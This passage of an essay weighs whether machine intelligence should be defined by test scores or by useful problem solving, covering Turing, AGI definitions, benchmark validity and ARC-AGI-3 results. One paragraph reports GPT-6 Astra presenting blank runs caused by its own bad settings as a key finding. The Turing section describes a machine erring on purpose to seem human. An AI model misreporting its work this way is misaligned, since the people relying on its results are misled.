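# Defining machine intelligence by test scores or by useful problem solving

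## Background on intelligence, benchmarks and capability claims

Machine intelligence is, roughly, the capacity of computer systems to do things that take intelligence when people do them. Researchers have never agreed on a sharper definition and have mostly used substitutes. Some measure a machine's intelligence by its test scores. Others care much less about scores and look at which useful problems it can solve. The disagreement matters in practice because companies, investors and governments act on public statements about what AI can do. They act in particular on the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks.

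A model with top test scores can still fall short at useful work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put its score at 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch then tried both models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that each model met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to an employee's work, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. The next generation did no better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met that bar, including the two at the top of the index.

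Models that do useful work can also fail simple tests. Fable 5.1 usually draws a basic chart acceptably at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the trial and now partly automates it. Yet when Google DeepMind researchers asked leading models to count coffee mugs in a picture, those from several companies got it wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects hundreds of such questions, which most people find easy.

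### Turing's substitution

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) opened with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a page without defining its terms. He reasoned that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, a Gallup poll could settle it, which he considered absurd.

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one based on a parlour game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator and answer typed questions. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The popular version, called the Turing test, has only a judge, a person and a machine.

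Turing's imitation game judges a machine by its performance, without examining its inner workings. The players' typed messages hide body and voice, since Turing saw no reason to penalise a machine for losing a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also compared the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

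But Turing's game tests whether a machine can seem human, which differs from doing well. One of his specimen questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the answer given is 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A system can therefore do worse in the game by being better than a person. Turing also saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied that it need not worry us if a machine plays the game well. That reply doesn't cover a machine that plays badly, so a poor performance shows very little about whether the machine thinks.

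Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. By the time OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed Turing's test in 2025, people were arguing about AGI, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that the result hardly made the news.

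### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about future wars, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people at jobs like running a mine or planning a battle.

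The researchers who popularised the term arrived at it independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed likely to cause offence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the phrase by email. Goertzel recounts this in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and says he heard of Gubrud's paper only years later. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he admits that he thought the term lacked pizazz. He did like its echo of the general factor, or g, a statistical factor that captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Goertzel thus linked the term to mental testing, whereas Gubrud had defined it by the work a machine could take over. Goertzel conceded that no real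 system is totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means outside abstract mathematics.

Companies then defined AGI in commercial terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American reports that, under an October 2025 agreement, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify any announcement that it has. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes how AGI's scope narrowed from any task a person can do, including fixing a car, to tasks done at a computer, and then to economically valuable computer tasks.

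People also confused breadth with skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* includes this example, along with the argument by Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived as soon as machines had language. Others require both breadth and expert skill. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which he acknowledges leaves out most actual jobs. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. Whether OpenAI was right to suggest in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be close depends on which of these definitions is used.

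### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For example, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts that each pair a picture with a question, and grouped them in families of four close variants. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of the picture that have no steam rising from them. The right answer is 4, and any other number scores nothing.

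Even with items this simple, the score depends on the scoring rule. On a single attempt at each prompt, the best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. They reached 100% when one success per family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across the whole family. The best of the five, which Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reached 92.4% under the stricter rule. Independent errors alone could explain a drop of that size, since a model that is right 98% of the time on each of four independent questions will get all four right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92).

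The choice of questions matters as much. A seed question entered this benchmark only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. The results therefore describe questions that the researchers picked because models had sometimes failed them, and are weaker evidence about easy questions in general. This somewhat reduces the conflict with Mollick, who had written two weeks earlier that the unevenness of the newest models was no longer a matter of simple errors. Simple errors still occur, though they are uncommon. How much an error rate of a few per cent matters depends on whether anyone is checking the output.

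Three technical terms recur in arguments over scores. The first is *harness*, the software around a model during a test: its tools, memory and settings. Kelly and colleagues kept it out of their results by asking for one answer to one prompt, which isn't possible in tests of longer work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems 240 real freelance projects, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. Its top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% the following July, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) points out that the harness had changed too. A second AI agent now acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending back faulty work. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, against $50 for its rivals, because it costs more to run. The score alone therefore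 doesn't show how much of the rise came from the model.

*Contamination* means that test items have leaked into a model's training data, so the model may be remembering answers. It is hard for outsiders to prove. OpenAI's model o3 solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, which take professional mathematicians hours, but Science News notes that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data while developing o3. This access makes the result harder to interpret, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Benchmark developers usually guard against contamination by keeping questions secret. Kelly and colleagues, for example, wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them.

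*Saturation* occurs when scores reach the ceiling and the test no longer separates good systems from better ones. This can happen fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Some benchmarks have plainer faults. In the same bulletin, Epoch judged three of four benchmarks it had reviewed to be flawed.

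### Ability, performance and realised value

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do something or has reached some level. The word "can" is ambiguous. It may refer to underlying ability, meaning what the system could do under suitable conditions, or to performance, meaning what it did on one occasion with a particular harness and budget. A speaker may also mean realised value, which is the benefit people get from the system rather than what it could do in a trial.

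One of GPT-6 Astra's tasks in Epoch's office test was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the blanks as a key finding about what those models could do. Hong and colleagues traced the blanks to the set-up, so those runs revealed almost nothing about the models' ability. Success is better evidence, because a model that solves a problem once, without luck or leaked answers, evidently has the ability, however often it fails on other attempts.

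The value people get from a model depends on more than its ability. Epoch gets some value from Fable 5.1's charts because they are good enough to use and somebody built them into the daily routine. Work that meets 65% of the standard may still help as a draft, but a person has to find and fix every fault, which reduces the saving. Price also matters. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, o3 cost about $30 a task in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News. Few people would pay that much for most tasks that take a person a few minutes.

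### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists have long asked what conclusions a test score supports. Their term *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, also applies to tests of machines. ARC-AGI is meant to test flexible reasoning by having a model study a few examples of a pattern and then complete a new grid. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Science News that it may only test how well a model recognises images, since older language models could solve similar puzzles once someone described the grids in words. If he is right, the scores accurately measure image recognition rather than flexible reasoning.

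*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, where 0 means the score is no help in a straight-line forecast and 1 means the outcome follows the score exactly. A test can predict an ability without measuring it. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, shoe size predicts reading skill fairly well because both grow with age. A test can also measure reasoning accurately but predict job performance poorly, if the job depends mostly on something else. David Rein of the evaluation group METR told Science News that the benchmarks companies report are of little use for judging real-world capability but reasonable for comparing one model with another.

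### The rival views

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes five meanings of AI, each with its own standard of measurement, and observes that nearly all the schools based on these meanings test machines by giving them tasks. The schools differ over which tasks to use and what the scores mean.

On the test view, intelligence is an ability that well-designed tests measure, whether or not the tasks are valuable. Under the practical-value view, people should judge machine intelligence by the valuable problems the machine solves. Researchers who follow Turing look for behaviour that an observer cannot tell from a person's. Others require a machine to work in some relevant way like a human mind or brain, and a few of them add that it must be conscious. Wang emphasises learning, treating what a system can do at a given moment as skill and intelligence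 as closer to the rate at which it gains new skills. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition of AGI contains a judgement about what is worth doing, so choosing among them is partly political.

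## Intelligence as what well-designed tests measure

The test view began with tests for people. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together 30 short tasks to assess children who had trouble learning. The tasks included naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and he compared each child's results with those of other children of the same age. Doing the tasks had little practical value in itself, but the scores predicted school performance well. Legg and Hutter (2007) review this history in *Universal Intelligence* before proposing a measure for machines. They report that most psychologists think standard intelligence tests reliably measure something important about people, though some doubt that it is the whole of intelligence.

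### The general factor

People's scores on quite different mental tests are correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles and at picturing a shape from another angle. The psychologist Charles Spearman inferred from such correlations that a general ability contributes to every mental task, and he called it the general factor, or g. Psychologists can't observe g directly, so they give people a range of tests and use a statistical method called factor analysis to estimate what the scores have in common. Some psychologists define intelligence as g. Others put g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it and narrower skills below those.

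The correlations are solid evidence that the tests measure something general in people, but weaker evidence about what it is. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares g with physical fitness. If researchers timed people at running and swimming and counted their sit-ups, those results would correlate too, and a general factor of fitness would emerge. But even a very fit person couldn't do every physical task, because human bodies can't function in most of the universe, including at the bottom of the sea. "General" here means general across the things people do. The evidence also comes only from people, and machines' scores might not correlate in the same way.

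In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter defend this definition, though it sounds circular. They argue that if intelligence isn't the ability to do any particular thing, and shows only in its effect on many tasks, then the abstract problems in the tests may be the most concrete description of it. Boring's definition is also practical, because two people who disagree about what "intelligence" means can still agree on a score.

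Boring's sentence doesn't settle which tests count. Psychologists expect a good test to give similar results when someone retakes it, to agree with other signs of intelligence, and to predict outcomes outside the test, such as later school results. Chollet points out that prediction brings in human values, because researchers validate tests against outcomes people care about. A defender can answer that validating an instrument differs from defining what it measures. Doctors trust thermometers partly because high readings go with illness, but temperature isn't illness. On this view, the tasks in a test can be worthless as long as the scores track an ability that matters elsewhere.

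### A universal measure

IQ scores don't carry over easily to machines. Psychologists set the average at 100 and report how far a person stands from it, so an IQ compares an individual with a population. Machines have no stable population, and one program may outperform another by many orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter worked on an absolute scale that could include people, dogs, flies and robots. After reviewing dozens of definitions, they concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

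Legg and Hutter then put this into mathematics. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to its actions by sending back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a reward when it is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Chess, a maze or an exam question can take the same form. They also require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1, which puts all environments on a common scale.

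An agent's universal intelligence is then a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while the results of a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have a very high K because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce them.

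Suppose, for simplicity, that only three environments exist, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits:

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.5** | **0.575** |

Agent A is perfect in the simplest environment and scores zero in the others, for a weighted total of 0.5. Agent B scores only 0.4 in the simplest environment but is perfect in the others, so its weighted total is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.575. B ranks higher because it does well in more environments, and it would still rank higher with any score above 0.25 in the simplest one.

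The weights reflect the simplicity of the environments, not their value. If the most complex environment were designing vaccines and the simplest were guessing which of two lights will come on, designing vaccines would count a quarter as much as guessing the light. An agent that could only design vaccines would score 0.125, well below A. Someone who defined intelligence by economic value would probably rank that agent above A.

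Legg and Hutter based the weights on simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A longer formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Test designers mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using the razor. With these weights, machines also score higher for using it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force because, although preferring simple explanations is sensible, nothing guarantees that the environments an agent meets will be simple.

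The measure ranks some familiar cases sensibly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward and that nobody could build, ranks highest. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They also consider it irrelevant how an agent gets its results, so a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

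Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. To prove that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program by checking what it produces. Some programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A researcher can therefore find a short program but often can't prove that it is the shortest.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test, as with randomness. A truly random sequence has no pattern, but nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians run a limited set of checks. If passing those checks were the definition of randomness, someone could write a sequence with an obvious pattern that counted as random because it passed them all. This is a good reply, but it also counts against Boring's view, since it implies that intelligence is more than what any particular set of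 tests measures and that test results are evidence of an ability, which can mislead.

Researchers can approximate the measure. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and replacing K with a quantity that is computable because it also accounts for a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. José Hernández-Orallo had already used related mathematics to write letter puzzles of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. People who took his test got intuitively reasonable results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that his puzzles don't react to what the test-taker does.

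A more serious difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language. In the toy case, suppose the programs for the two harder environments are each one bit longer in another language. Their weights fall to 1/8 and 1/16, B's total drops to 0.3875, and A wins with 0.5, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter recommend a simple reference language and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. Better approximations wouldn't help, because the ranking depends on the language.

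### A human list of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from people, the only existing example of general intelligence. On their definition, an AGI has to be at least as versatile and as proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. For the details they rely on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of factor analysis. They adapted it into ten abilities and gave each one 10% of the total:

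| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

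These models are now old, but the table shows that a profile can reveal a weakness that a single score does not. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus, and zero for storing new memories. It could not learn something from a user and reliably retain it, which almost any adult can do. Mathematics benchmarks alone would not have revealed this.

A list of abilities taken from psychology is also harder to change after a system has been tested. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach with fixing its ten-part structure in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop an ability on which the system did poorly. The paper distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the decisions people later made for AI, including how to adapt and weight the tests.

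Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would earn nine points towards AGI from the two, yet Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average with a measure based on coherence across abilities. The choice of averaging rule can greatly change the total. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total from 57% to 0%.

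Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the abilities equally to prioritise breadth. A stronger defence is that the weights don't affect whether a system qualifies as AGI, because they reserve the term for a score of 100%, which requires full marks on all ten abilities. The weights only affect how close a system that falls short appears to be, so a headline such as "57% of the way to AGI" is much more arbitrary than the verdict that GPT-5 was not AGI.

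The choice of which abilities to test affects the verdict. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains from an established list of sixteen broad abilities, which includes smell, touch and bodily movement. They did so to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight. A system with perfect mental abilities and no physical ones would score 0.5 on that scale, while Hendrycks and colleagues could give it 100%. Psychology doesn't settle which is right, because the disagreement is over what people want the word "intelligence" to cover.

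A list drawn up for people may also suit machines badly. Legg and Hutter argue that a test for people rests on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions. That assumption is safe with people, but a program could combine separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, get a respectable IQ, and be next to useless outside the test. Some items also lose their meaning, because tasks that can separate one person from another, such as remembering digits and doing arithmetic, are trivial for a computer.

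Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent such shortcuts by testing many narrow abilities separately. They specify kinds of task instead of publishing one fixed set of questions, so testers can use new questions and the best evaluations available at the time, which makes the tests harder to game. The tests give a machine no credit for abilities that people lack, which is fair if the aim is to find out whether AI has caught up with people. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. An employer could find a system with a low score very useful, or one with a perfect score too expensive.

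### Efficiency at learning

Chollet argues that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, no matter how many are used. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. Skill is therefore evidence of intelligence in people, but not in Deep Blue, whose engineers supplied much of what it needed to play. Building it taught researchers little about human thought, and nothing in it transferred beyond similar board games.

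Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five learnt the video game *Dota 2* from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. Its results showed skill at the game but little ability to deal with anything new.

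Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knew and how much experience it needed. His full formula is long, but it amounts to averaging the following over a chosen set of tasks:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the part of the solution the system started with. *Experience* is the relevant new information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the final test departs from what worked during practice. If the simplest rule that succeeds during practice also succeeds in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

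Two systems could both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5. The first has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.6, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5. A skill benchmark would give them equal scores, but the first system is twice as intelligent by Chollet's definition.

The formula includes task value because somebody has to decide which tasks matter. Chollet calls the value of one set of tasks over another "entirely subjective" and would give no weight to tasks with no bearing on human life. This puts him closer to the practical-value view than Legg and Hutter, who weight tasks by simplicity. He still differs from that view because he would give a low score to a system that solved an important problem after a vast amount of training, even though the people who needed the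 solution might not care how much training it took.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. Legg and Hutter discuss a case that supports this doubt. A young child learns and adapts quickly, while an adult knows more and avoids mistakes that the child would make. People can reasonably call either the more intelligent, depending on whether they mean the ability to learn or the ability to cope now. Chollet offers his definition as a guide to building better tests and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition.

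Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks a test should cover. People are good at finding short routes between a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They solve two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that a test has to start from a chosen range of tasks. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem treats all problems as equally likely, whereas they give simple ones more weight. That answer is correct, but it makes the choice of weights even more important.

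Chollet's formula also depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. For a practical test, he recommends relying only on knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early: that objects persist and hold together, that some objects pursue goals, and how small numbers and basic geometry work. This excludes language, arrows and familiar games. The problems should also be new to the system and its developers.

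### ARC-AGI-3

Those recommendations led to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which the ARC Prize foundation now runs. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. The number of actions is a measure of experience, so a player who needs fewer has learnt more from each one.

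AI models at first scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, but OpenAI argued that this still understated the model's ability because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

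When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, the foundation tested it in two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. That run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so keeping track of earlier work evidently mattered far more than reasoning harder at each step.

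Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did so. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in under two months.

Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard harness puts all models under the same conditions and also tests whether they can decide what to write down. The adapter is closer to the conditions for the human players, who didn't forget their reasoning after each move, so 99.9% is the more relevant figure for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra could not solve all of them.

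With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could solve the games. Astra kept track of objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it invented while playing.

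This is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. It doesn't measure Astra's intelligence by Chollet's full definition, because an action count covers only what happens during the game and leaves out everything the model absorbed in training, which belongs under priors. In 2019 Chollet wrote that researchers should not use such a test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, and a model that has read much of the internet surely has more. Defenders of the result can reply that the games are new and don't depend on language or facts, so most of that knowledge shouldn't help. It is harder to say how much training on other games and puzzles helps.

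Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter.

Engineering can also help a weaker model score well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a freely available Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, offline on a single graphics card. The system tried short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition for such systems, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices working together. Chollet had argued that a program can embody its engineer's intelligence without having any of its own. Frieder's system worked out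 the rules of each game itself, but part of the credit belongs to the person who designed the method it used.

ARC Prize had warned at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning when Astra saturated the benchmark. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus calls the result impressive but expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he does not reject testing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, however, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

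### Who chooses the tasks

Critics of the test view can object that the results depend on who picks the tasks. ARC Prize openly replaces its tests as models master them, to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. But if researchers keep looking for tasks that machines fail, they will find a gap as long as any such task exists, however much the machines improve.

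People have complained about this for decades. The writer Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time a computer managed something like playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". Chollet defends the critics on the grounds that skill at a game was good evidence of intelligence in people but turned out to be poor evidence in machines, so they were right to stop relying on it. This defence works for Deep Blue but less well for ARC-AGI-3, which its designers built to prevent that kind of shortcut. The designers can fairly say that the games cover a narrow range, but Astra did learn them, and mostly in fewer moves than people needed. ARC Prize's case is stronger because it stated the limits of the test before anyone passed it.

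Choosing the tasks in a test makes the results arbitrary only if a different reasonable choice would produce a very different ranking. Somebody also chooses the events in a decathlon, and the winner is still a better all-round athlete than most people. When people take intelligence tests, different reasonable choices of tasks usually produce much the same ranking, which is why Spearman's correlations were so important.

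For machines, rankings on different ARC tests only partly match. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 finish in the same order on ARC-AGI-2, the last version with static grids, as they do on ARC-AGI-3. Lower down, the order can reverse. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 61.4%, but on ARC-AGI-3 Inkling scored 2.55% and Grok 10.05%. Differences in harness may explain some of this. Still, which of the two models counts as more intelligent depends on the test, even though both tests come from the same foundation and follow the same theory of intelligence.

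## Intelligence as solving problems that people value

Someone with a tax return to file wants to know which model, Inkling or Grok, will get it right, and has little reason to care which is more intelligent. The practical-value view holds that machines in general should be judged this way, by how well they solve problems that people value.

### The argument

The case for the view has three premises and a conclusion:

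1. People want AI for its solutions, such as working software or a new drug.
2. Abstract intelligence matters in a machine only as a means to those solutions.
3. People can check a solution without settling what intelligence is.
4. Debate and measurement should therefore turn to valuable problems.

The first premise is true of nearly everyone who pays for AI. It leaves out researchers who build programs to find out how minds work, and abilities that people fear. A government may want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but a measure that counted only solutions people want would miss that ability.

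The second premise can be true even if abstract intelligence is worth measuring. A firm that hires a trainee often doesn't know what problems will come up in five years, so it looks for general ability, which it wants only as a means to solving them. People could have the same reason to measure general ability in machines. Defenders of the practical-value view can answer that a general score is then worth using only if it predicts useful work, and that researchers can test whether it does.

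The third premise resembles Turing's decision to replace a question nobody could settle with one that people could. It holds best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line and a programmer can run the code. But a hospital may need years to learn whether a new ward serves its patients well, and even then the staff may disagree about why.

The conclusion follows reasonably well as advice about what to measure, but it doesn't follow that intelligence *is* solving valuable problems. Farmers want rain because it helps their crops grow, but the size of a harvest is a poor measure of rainfall. Gary Marcus accepts something like the advice but rejects the definition. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he urges companies to build specialised tools for science, medicine and education, yet calls economic definitions of AGI "fundamentally misguided".

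### Jobs as tests

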